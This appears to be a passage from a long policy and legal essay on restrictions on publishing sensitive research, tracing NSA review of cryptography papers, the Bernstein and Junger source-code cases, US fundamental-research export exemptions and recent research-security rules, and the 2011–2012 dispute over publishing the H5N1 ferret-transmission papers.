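The secrecy orders against Davida and the scrambler's inventors both ended within six months, and no judge had reviewed either. The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that no court had ever examined whether a secrecy order was justified, although defence agencies had requested more than 41,000 of them in 40 years. Newspapers supported Davida and the scrambler's inventors, but an inventor who obeyed the order and kept quiet would not have had that support.

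### Grants and voluntary review

The NSA also tried to use funding to influence research. In 1975 it claimed that it alone could fund cryptography, according to Pierce, but the NSF's lawyers found no legal basis for the claim. Two years later an NSF official agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, provided the NSF could ignore any objection that came without reasons.

In the summer of 1980 Inman objected to NSF grant proposals from Rivest and Adleman, two of RSA's inventors. He wrote that their likely results would seriously harm national security if openly published, and suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead. The NSF funded both. Adleman's award, in December 1980, required him to report any result that might need classification and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same clause for Rivest as unnecessary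 and contrary to its own policy. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. The two sides agreed on different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981. According to Pierce, another cryptographer turned down an NSF grant because he feared NSA control of his work.

Meanwhile Inman had asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to look for a compromise. In 1980 it set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. The nine members were university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. The NSA wanted a law with criminal penalties for publishing sensitive cryptographic work without its clearance. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of its members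 had sought a security clearance, so they could not see the agency's evidence. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme, which they recommended in 1981 as a trial.

Under the scheme, the NSA would consult the technical societies and announce which subjects concerned it. Authors working on those subjects could send the agency a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any proposed cuts, changes or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could refuse to take part, and those that took part could ignore the agency's advice.

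Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were needed. The NSA's own reservations show that his fear was reasonable. The agency disliked the precedent of voluntary review and disliked reviewing papers that referees were already reading. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might get through, and expected the risk to grow as more researchers entered the field.

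According to Wallerstein, the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and raised concerns about two, both of which were resolved with the authors. But Pierce, quoting the journalist James Bamford, reported that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. The figures do not support so strong a claim, since cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year at the time. However, many of the 46 may have come from institutions such as MIT, which had been sending its work to the agency anyway.

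It is unclear how long the scheme lasted. Authors had little reason to keep using it, since taking part gave them no protection from ITAR and there was no penalty for staying away. The scheme also suited a small field. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen active cryptographers, most of whom worked together, and a single agency with the skill to judge their papers. Neither condition could last once banks and software companies wanted their own ciphers. Pierce wanted Congress to replace ITAR's controls on cryptography papers with a narrower system of review, but the rules were still in force when Daniel Bernstein asked about them in 1992.

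### What Bernstein wanted to publish

Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had invented a cipher called Snuffle. He built it from a one-way hash function, a procedure that converts any input into a usually shorter output from which nobody can recover the input. ITAR controlled ciphers but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd because a programmer could easily turn one into the other, and he wrote Snuffle partly to show this.

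He wanted to publish a paper with equations and analysis, the C source code, and instructions in English that restated the code line by line. The code took up less than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

In June 1992 Bernstein submitted the material to the State Department, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export the paper, the code or the instructions. Putting them on the internet would count as an export because foreigners could read them. After a long, fruitless correspondence about what the rules covered, he sued on 21 February 1995. Four months later the department conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence but still claimed control over the code and the English instructions.

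### The rulings in *Bernstein*

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment. In December the court held that ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint.

Late that year President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge new rules. Encryption was no longer a munition, but Commerce treated it more strictly than other software, without the usual exemptions for publicly available software and fundamental research. A researcher could print encryption code in a book and send it abroad, but needed a licence to send the same code on a disk or post it online. Officials could refuse a licence whenever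 they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. The applicant could not challenge the decision in court.

Patel struck down these rules too, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997). Her injunction did not take effect during the government's appeal. On 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her judgment by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

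Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to express ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes. She also rejected the idea that speech loses its protection if it has any practical function. She noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not entitle officials to require a licence to speak.

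She then applied the safeguards that *Freedman v. Maryland* had set for film censors. The rules failed because they put no firm limit on delay and allowed no court review. The government could still have tried to show that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, as it had against *The Progressive*, but it did not make that argument about Snuffle.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to exchange ideas, but thought most people who receive encryption code want to protect their messages and have no interest in reading the code. He therefore considered exporting it closer to conduct than to speech. He thought Bernstein could challenge the rules as they applied to his own work, but could not ask the court to strike them down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but acknowledged that Nelson had a point, and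 suggested the Supreme Court take the case.

The majority limited its holding to source code as cryptographers use it. In a footnote, it expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle included none and neither side had offered evidence about how cryptographers might use object code to communicate. Mark and Scher are therefore wrong to write that the court denied object code the status of speech. The judges left in place Patel's broader order, which also covered object code and encryption devices, but only because they could not sever parts of the regulations without rewriting them.

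### How the case ended

On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the panel issued its opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. A withdrawn opinion binds no court, though lawyers still borrow its reasoning.

The larger group of judges never heard the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department issued new rules that let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified the department and the NSA at the same time. Bernstein's lawyers objected that nobody had to notify the government before printing the same code on paper. The appeals court sent the case back to Patel to consider the new rules.

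At a hearing in October 2002, the government promised not to enforce parts of the remaining restrictions, according to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to. In 2003 Patel dismissed the case as unripe, meaning that the threat to Bernstein was too hypothetical for a court to rule on. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accuses the government of relaxing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The timing of the rule changes in 1999 and 2000 fits that charge, though software companies had also been pressing for looser rules. Bernstein could publish, and the government avoided an appeals ruling that would have bound it in later disputes.

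### *Junger v. Daley*

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, brought a similar challenge in August 1996. He taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if its code fell under the controls.

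A district judge ruled against Junger in July 1998, reasoning that people export encryption code mainly for what it does. The Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* on 4 April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He did not rule on object code.

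The court did not strike down the export rules. It said that judges should consider what code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security could outweigh the right to share it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rules would directly and materially reduce it. Because Commerce had changed the rules since the district judge's ruling, the court sent the case back for him to decide whether Junger could still challenge them.

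The two appeals courts protected source code differently. The Ninth Circuit's approach invalidates a licensing system with no firm deadlines and no judicial review unless the government proves that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security. The Sixth Circuit did not require the danger to be immediate, which made it easier for the government to win by proving that the harm was real. Only the Sixth Circuit's decision is still precedent, and it binds federal courts in just four states.

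### What the controls delayed

Bernstein waited more than seven years between his first request and the rule that let him post source code without a licence. The controls probably did little to keep Snuffle from foreign governments, since anyone abroad with a printed copy could have typed in its four pages. They did more to hinder other cryptographers, who test a cipher by running its code and need an electronic copy to do so easily. The controls also led to a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann after PGP, the encryption program he wrote, appeared on the internet.

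The controls probably had a larger effect on commercial products. American companies often sold weaker encryption abroad because they could not get licences for the strong version. Most customers use whatever protection comes with their software, so the NSA could read more messages. Reading foreign messages had been valuable before. American codebreakers helped win the Battle of Midway, and in 1972 the NSA deciphered the Soviet negotiating position during arms talks. A State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that wider use of encryption would also help terrorists and drug smugglers hide their plans.

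Weak products exposed their users to thieves and foreign spies as well. By the early 1980s American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer, and estimates of losses from electronic theft ranged from $100 million to $3 billion a year. Wallerstein recognised that too much secrecy in cryptography could damage national security, because businesses would need strong ciphers to stop foreign agents from tampering with their data. Public-key methods, including the one Rivest and Adleman helped invent, later became a basis for secure payments and private communication on the internet. Open publication also let researchers find bad ciphers. In 1982 they broke an early public-key system that its inventors had published.

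Outsiders can see these benefits much more easily than the losses to intelligence, because the agencies rarely disclose which messages they could no longer read after strong encryption spread. On the public evidence, the case for licensing researchers' papers and source code was weak, since printed publication remained unrestricted and the government did not claim in court that Snuffle posed an immediate danger. The case for controlling finished products was stronger because those controls could change what millions of people used, though many of those people were the customers and allies whom strong encryption would have protected.

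## The American exemption for fundamental research

In August 1982, American officials used the arms-export rules that had troubled cryptographers against an optics conference. The Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers was holding its annual symposium in San Diego, with scientists from 30 countries. Hours before it opened, the Commerce Department sent the organisers a telegram warning that some talks might break export regulations. Defense Department representatives then called authors to a hotel room and asked whether the department had sponsored their work and whether they had cleared their papers, according to Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology*. One engineer recalled that nobody told him to withdraw, but he pulled his presentations after thinking about the penalties.

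Hajime Sakai, who taught physics at the University of Massachusetts, said defence officials had forbidden him to present two papers, although everything in them came from open literature or his own unclassified experiment (Ackland and Atlas, 1982, *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*).

Reports differ on how many papers the authors withdrew. Ackland and Atlas counted more than 90 of about 500, and Science News about 100, while Physics Today later gave more than 150 of 626. The higher figure is probably closer, since Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, also put the number at nearly 150 in Physics Today in February 1983.

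All the papers came from Defense Department contracts, and none was classified. A department spokesman said most of them needed a munitions licence because Soviet and East European scientists would be in the audience. Stephen Bryen, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, believed the action had averted "a significant security disaster". But Corson expected officials to clear many of the papers for the published proceedings. Unless the authors cut the sensitive parts first, the four Russians at the conference could later read them there.

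### The Corson panel

Corson was then chairing a National Academies panel on scientific secrecy, which the Defense Department and the NSF sponsored. The panel heard from officials of the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a lot of American military technology and had given some exchange visitors intelligence assignments. But it concluded that universities and open publication were the source of "very little" of the loss. The panel worried less about papers than about the know-how a visitor gains from working on a project for a long time.

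The panel recommended no restrictions on university research unless the technology met four conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It had direct military applications, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit from it in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other possible sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

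The last condition alone would have exempted most academic work, because few fields are studied in only one country. The panel thought officials should consider classifying government-funded research that would soon lead to military products. That left a small "gray area" of work that met all four conditions but did not warrant classification. Contracts for this work could bar nationals of named countries from the project and give the funding agency 60 days to seek changes to a manuscript. The university would keep the right to publish, and officials would not use export controls.

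The Defense Department adopted something like the manuscript review. In September 1982 Under Secretary Richard DeLauer told the armed services to require advance copies of papers from the basic research they funded, "for comment and not for approval". But in February 1983 organisers cancelled a session on military optical fibres in New Orleans after the Army called one of its papers sensitive and all the speakers withdrew. In a nearby hall, Hughes Aircraft displayed its own optical-fibre system, which had a possible use in anti-tank missiles, and the Army did not complain. That same month the White House disbanded an interagency group that had written seven drafts of a policy and agreed on none.

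### National Security Decision Directive 189

President Reagan set the policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research, industrial development, design and production. The definition therefore depends on what scientists in a field normally do with their results, regardless of how dangerous a particular result is.

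Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded work, the government must use classification. Before making an award, each agency must decide whether to classify the research, and it must review its awards periodically. It may not otherwise restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Reagan went further than the Corson panel by leaving no grey area in which an agency could impose limits milder than classification by contract.

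Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone, while *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned of a loophole in both the directive and the memorandum that accompanied it to the Cabinet. The exception for statutes is certainly broad, because it already covered the export-control laws and Congress can add to it. The directive is also presidential policy, so a later president could withdraw it.

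None has done so, but officials have not always followed it. Contract restrictions multiplied after the September 2001 attacks, and in June 2008 the Pentagon told its agencies to stop putting security limits on unclassified fundamental research, according to *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS reported that Under Secretary Ashton Carter later repeated the instruction in nearly identical words, but it did not know what had prompted him. The repetition suggests that some contracting officers were still adding such limits.

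### How a project gains or loses the exemption

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on dual-use technology, sets out the legal form of the exemption in *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Technology or software from fundamental research is exempt from the controls if the researchers intend to publish it, which requires that they be free to do so without restriction. Unlike the directive, the bureau's definition also requires that the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

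Some reviews before publication do not affect the exemption. A university may delay a paper briefly to protect patent rights, and a sponsor may check that it does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. Federal laboratories may also review their own scientists' work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), sending a manuscript to a journal's referees, at home or abroad, counts as publishing it if the author wants it to be published. An American author therefore does not need the licence that the University of Liverpool warns its researchers about. Some encryption software, however, remains under the controls even after publication.

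Suppose the university group with the water-plant model has a Defense Department grant that does not limit publication, and intends to publish its paper, code and model weights. The group's foreign doctoral student can work on the code without a licence, even if it would otherwise be on the control list. He still needs no licence if the sponsor checks drafts for confidential plant data, or if the grant contains a general reminder that the government can classify research.

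In the second year the researchers use the model to find a serious flaw in operating plants. The department offers more money if it can block publication on security grounds. Once the university signs, the researchers are no longer free to publish the results covered by the new condition, and those results lose the exemption. If the code is on the list for the student's country, showing it to him is now a deemed export. The university must then get a licence, take him off that part of the work or persuade the department to drop the condition.

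Universities could also refuse the money. In the early 1980s, major universities stayed out of a $225 million Pentagon electronics programme because it restricted foreign staff and publication, Ackland and Atlas reported.

If the department later clears the results and gives up its control over them, they become exempt again. But the exemption applies only "once" the restrictions have gone, so it would probably not cover an unlicensed disclosure to the student before then.

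The exemption covers a project's results but not everything used to produce them. If a company lends the group controlled software, the student may need a licence to use it. Technology or software that researchers decide to keep restricted also loses the exemption and becomes subject to the export regulations, whatever their reason. Withholding model weights because they are dangerous might therefore bring them under export control, as it might under the British rules. Whether the group then needed a licence would depend on the control list and on who received the weights.

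### Research security since 2021

The government has since paid more attention to whom researchers work with. On 14 January 2021, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 to protect federally supported research from foreign governments. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Biden administration kept it and told agencies to collect more information from universities and to require research security programmes. Directive 189 remained in force.

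In Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security*, Michael Shannon, a former government investigator, estimates that 95 percent of US-funded researchers have international connections and that 75 to 80 percent of those researchers have failed to report something. He thinks most omissions are paperwork errors and 3 to 5 percent are deliberate. His figures come from a company that sells research-security assessments, so they may not be typical.

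Congress then used the defence act for fiscal year 2025 to bar the Pentagon from funding fundamental research at a university in collaboration with academic institutions on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list, or with their employees. It later extended the ban to 2026 funds. According to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026), the list names 130 institutions, most of them Chinese and the rest Russian or Iranian, and has included prominent civilian universities since July 2026. An assistant secretary can waive the ban case by case in the interests of national security.

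In January 2026, the Pentagon stopped funding companies on its list of Chinese military companies and ordered yearly spot checks of at least a quarter of ordinary fundamental research awards, according to AIP's *DOD increases restrictions on fundamental research with foreign entities*. Every award that already carries security measures gets a check. Under criteria the department published in March, certain past co-authorships can also affect a researcher's eligibility for funding, according to Michigan State University's notice to faculty, *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*.

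In July the NSF announced a wider ban for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. It had previously decided case by case whether to fund research with organisations on several departments' restricted lists, or with those organisations' employees. Now it would refuse to fund any. Senior researchers on a grant could not hold a post at such an organisation or take research money from it. They and their universities would have to certify compliance, and a false certificate could expose them to claims for repayment and penalties, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026).

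The White House budget office had proposed an even broader measure in May, a ban on federally funded collaborations with entire "countries of concern", chiefly China. *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays reports in *Science*, gives October as the date of the revised version.

These bans restrict how researchers conduct unclassified work, though none changes the export exemption directly or forbids anyone to publish a finished result. Directive 189 allows such restrictions only where a statute provides for them. The Pentagon's ban on listed institutions rests on a statute, but a ban that an agency adopts by itself needs some other statutory basis. A project that breaks a ban could also lose its exemption. The export rule treats limits on who may take part in government-funded research as security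 controls, and exempts the results only if the researchers have satisfied every such control.

### The dispute over tighter rules

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their ties with listed institutions and with successors to the Confucius Institutes, Chinese state-backed language centres. The universities risked losing future federal research funding, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026). The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence.

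In October the department reported more than 80 "termination-related actions" in a release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* (2026). Some of these actions were precautionary and concerned organisations not on the list, so the threat to funding led universities to cut ties that the ban did not cover.

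Officials who want tighter rules argue that American taxpayers are helping China's armed forces. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated Pentagon-funded research and counted about 1,400 papers with Chinese partners between June 2023 and June 2025. More than 700 involved institutions tied to China's defence research and industry, according to the committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. These figures show how common the collaborations were, but not what China learned from them beyond what it could have read in the published papers. The committee's argument is stronger if joint work passes on skills that never appear in print, which was also the Corson panel's concern.

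Some members of Congress want to go further. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in September 2025, would deny all federal funding for fundamental research with any Chinese university that supports national defence, even if the university is not on a list. According to Mayer Brown, a failed amendment to the 2026 defence act would have required universities to track researchers after they left and report their later work with designated foreign entities.

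University associations accept some restrictions. The Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities supported extending the Pentagon's existing funding ban. But they opposed the SAFE Research Act, part of the House defence bill, which would have restricted federal funding for researchers with ties to adversary countries. AAVMC (2025), the association of veterinary colleges, published a higher-education position calling the Act "problematically broad" and duplicative of existing policy. The two university associations also thought that a proposed limit on the foreign jobs defence researchers could take after their projects would be unenforceable.

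A study released on 13 October by the research technology company Digital Science (2026) gives both sides some support. Xueying Han examined more than 3 million publications from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged US federal funding, representing about 1.9 million researchers with American affiliations. She compared the affiliations with lists of restricted organisations kept by the United States and its allies. Only 2 percent of the researchers had both an American and a restricted affiliation in the same year. The share of papers with a restricted affiliation fell by 30 percent between 2018 and 2025.

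Han also found a gap in the current checks. Of the researchers who had been affiliated with both a restricted organisation and an American institution, 48.2 percent had held the American affiliation for two years or less. She counted 14,549 short-term researchers over the decade. Visitors usually appear in the records under their American host, so disclosure rules may miss their earlier ties. Rather than general restrictions on collaboration, she recommends screening all researchers consistently, matching the checks to the sensitivity of the work and sometimes imposing a waiting period.

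The study measures affiliations, so it cannot show whether any visitor took sensitive knowledge home. Digital Science has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the database Han used. The company says the same database supplied examples for a Select Committee report on the Energy Department. Even so, her figures support targeted screening more than a ban on whole countries, which would stop many ordinary collaborations to reach a small group of researchers.

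## The H5N1 bird flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo, had reached a similar result. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for Fouchier's work.

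H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60 percent of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it by then had died. Some scientists thought the true death rate was lower, since mild cases often go unrecorded. Those known patients had caught it from birds, and virologists had long disagreed about whether it could spread from person to person. Ferrets are the best laboratory stand-in for humans in flu research, so the two ferret studies suggested that it could. Health officials needed to know this, but a detailed account might also help someone make a virus that could start a pandemic.

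Fouchier's description of the work added to the alarm. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that he told the Malta audience one finding was "very bad news" and one of his experiments was "really, really stupid". Counter-terrorism officials in Europe and America took notice.

Ron Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for a 2007 Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate misuse of dangerous organisms. American officials had reviewed his proposal, and the Dutch environment ministry had licensed the experiments after checking that the laboratory could contain the virus. But the ministry had not considered whether the results should be published.

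### The American board recommends redaction

The NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should print the papers in full. The board's members come from outside the government, and NSABB (2012) describes its job as advising the health secretary, the NIH director and other federal bodies with an interest in the life sciences. The board's 22 voting members and about two dozen other members and advisers discussed the papers for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of e-mails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

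On 21 November 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. It wanted health officials to learn that H5N1 could adapt to mammals without giving anyone the means to make such a strain. The board had never before advised cutting passages from a paper, as the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament in a letter. Her letter is in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the papers on bird flu from the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house.

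The board could not enforce its advice. The government did not classify either paper, and American law did not stop the authors from posting them online. The authors still accepted the cuts, under protest, and the journals delayed publication. The government also funded research in their field, which gave the authors a reason to comply even if nobody threatened their grants. In January 2012 flu researchers also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

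Redaction would only work if scientists with a good reason to see the missing details could still get them, and nobody had built a system for that. Someone would have had to choose and vet the recipients and bind people in many countries to secrecy, and a single leak could have made the redaction useless. Countries where the virus was circulating had an especially strong claim to the information. They also supplied the virus samples that foreign laboratories studied, and under a 2011 World Health Organization (WHO) agreement they could expect to share in the benefits. They might have stopped sending samples if Americans decided which of their scientists could read the results.

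Four months after recommending redaction, the board was still calling for a workable way to share sensitive findings, and acknowledged that many of the obstacles were legal.

In February 2012 the Dutch government licensed Fouchier's group to disclose details of its H5N1 research to 19 named people at a WHO meeting in Geneva. Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for export licences, described the conditions to a parliamentary committee, whose debate of 8 March is among the Tweede Kamer papers. The recipients had to return any information at the end, and a Dutch official supervised the meeting. These conditions were practical for two days in one building, but not for laboratories that would need the data whenever they tested a new virus.

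### The WHO meeting

The WHO held the meeting on 16 and 17 February at the request of the Dutch and American governments. It brought together flu and public-health specialists and representatives of both journals. They concluded that a redacted paper would add no value and that, on public-health grounds, the journals should eventually publish everything. Publication would first require a better public explanation of the research and a review of the safety and security questions it raised. They also wanted the pause in experiments to continue until the precautions that laboratories should take had been reviewed.

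In a letter of 7 March in the Tweede Kamer papers, six Dutch ministers accepted the health experts' view of the benefits but pointed out that no specialist in security or weapons proliferation had attended their meeting. The ministers wanted a separate assessment of those risks before anyone published. Karen Gerbrands, an MP who thought nobody should have done the research, complained that virologists had dominated the Geneva panel, including members of the Rotterdam group. She had a point, because flu researchers were judging whether their own field should face restrictions. But the panel had supported publication only on condition of a security review, so it had not claimed to settle the security question itself.

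### The second vote

In Geneva, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented data they had not yet made public and clarified what their experiments had shown. Both then revised their manuscripts. The US health department called the NSABB back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March, where members questioned the authors, heard from journal editors and foreign experts, and received a classified briefing.

The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper after further scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side.

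The majority thought neither paper would help anyone cause harm in the near future. As they read the data, the altered viruses did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They still wanted Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would let someone make a virus with both properties.

The majority had also become more convinced of the benefits. New information about how H5N1 was evolving in nature suggested that laboratories monitoring wild viruses could use the findings to recognise dangerous changes. Governments might also use the findings to decide which vaccines to stockpile. The majority also worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding health information from them, which could damage the cooperation that pandemic planning depends on.

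The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper could help someone cause harm almost immediately. They accepted his claim that his viruses spread through the air between ferrets, and thought the viruses appeared as dangerous as the natural strain they came from. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with milder strains. They also expected less benefit, because wild viruses might evolve along other paths, and looking for the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. The existing monitoring system was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

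The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the virus was both lethal and airborne, as well as about how much risk to accept, even though all 18 had read the same manuscript and could question its author. An American court would face the same difficulty if it applied Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case. In *The Progressive*'s case, Judge Warren had to resolve a similar dispute between experts without having their training.

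On 20 April, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and health secretary Kathleen Sebelius agreed with the board and had told the journals so, as Akst reported in *The Scientist*. *Nature* editor Philip Campbell had already said he would publish as soon as possible, "subject to any outstanding regulatory or legal issues", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Kawaoka's paper came out that spring, but Fouchier still needed his own government's permission to publish.

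### The Dutch export licence

The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise. The government had no advisory board like the NSABB and no law on dangerous publications. According to Arms Control Law, many officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper outright. But Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who had worked on the biosecurity code, explains in *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) that the only tool they could find was the export licence.

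The licence requirement came from the European Union's dual-use regulation. Its list of controlled items follows lists from the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons. According to the opinion piece *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (2013), the EU controls covered 102 pathogens, including H5N1. They also covered written instructions for making such material.

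Bleker told the committee on 8 March that an author who published controlled information in *Science* was exporting it from the EU and needed a licence. For the time being, he would also require a licence to publish in a Dutch or European journal, because people outside the EU could read those too. He had discussed this with his German and British counterparts and acknowledged that opinions differed.

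Henk Jan Ormel, a Christian Democrat MP, replied that by this reasoning a scientist would need an export licence to publish in a small-town newspaper. He also asked whether Fouchier had broken the law by presenting results at a conference. Bleker said that was possible but he could not judge it. He agreed that nobody could control every scientific publication through export rules, and said he was applying them here because H5N1 was on the list.

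The licensing law was meant for shipments, and its test did not suit a journal article. Officials normally examine who will receive an item and what the recipient intends to do with it. They could do that for the 19 people in Geneva, but a published article has no identifiable recipient. Bleker said he would weigh security, the risk of the information reaching the wrong people, public health and the value of free scientific discussion, which in effect meant making the same kind of judgment as the NSABB.

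Fouchier refused to apply for an export licence. The economics ministry's lawyers had concluded that the exemption for basic research did not cover his paper, but he feared that applying would set a precedent for other scientists. According to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, he told reporters that he would never apply for permission to publish a manuscript in a journal and was prepared to go to court over what he considered censorship. Publishing without a licence could have brought him up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000.

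Parliament debated the dispute on 19 April. The Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (2012), shows that the Socialist MP Henk van Gerven accused the government of scientific censorship and proposed a motion to lift the ban. Bleker denied there was a ban. He said the law only prohibited exporting the manuscript without a licence, and that he was still waiting for an application. The distinction made little difference to Fouchier, who could not lawfully publish until an official agreed. American courts would have treated such a rule as a prior restraint.

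On 23 April the government held its own meeting for 30 experts. This time it invited specialists in security and weapons proliferation, along with both authors, the journals, the WHO, and representatives of countries including Indonesia and Vietnam. Bleker later explained in the Tweede Kamer papers that the meeting was meant to inform the government's decision, not to reach its own conclusions.

Soon after the debate in parliament, Fouchier gave in and applied for the licence under protest. Bleker had granted it by 27 April, at most eight days after telling parliament that he was waiting for an application. His one-page letter, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Bleker, 2012), mentioned two considerations, the NSABB's favourable advice and the American government's decision to accept it. An American panel whose advice was not binding even in the United States had thus helped to settle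 a legally binding Dutch decision. Schippers had already told MPs that she was uncomfortable about looking to the NSABB because the Netherlands had no similar body.

*Science* published Fouchier's paper on 22 June 2012. By then the NSABB, in the United States, had already read two versions, so the export licence mattered more for deciding whether the paper could be published worldwide than for keeping the manuscript inside the EU.

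### The "basic scientific research" exemption

The Erasmus Medical Center still wanted a court to rule that Fouchier had never needed a licence. The EU regulation exempts information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research". It defines this research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim".

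Fouchier considered his study basic research, but he also said it would help with monitoring viruses and developing vaccines and drugs. Van der Bruggen found this inconsistent. The two claims are compatible, since research can be useful without having a particular use as its main aim. But Fouchier had to emphasise practical uses to persuade the NSABB and the WHO that the benefits justified the risk, and this made it easier for officials to call the work practical.

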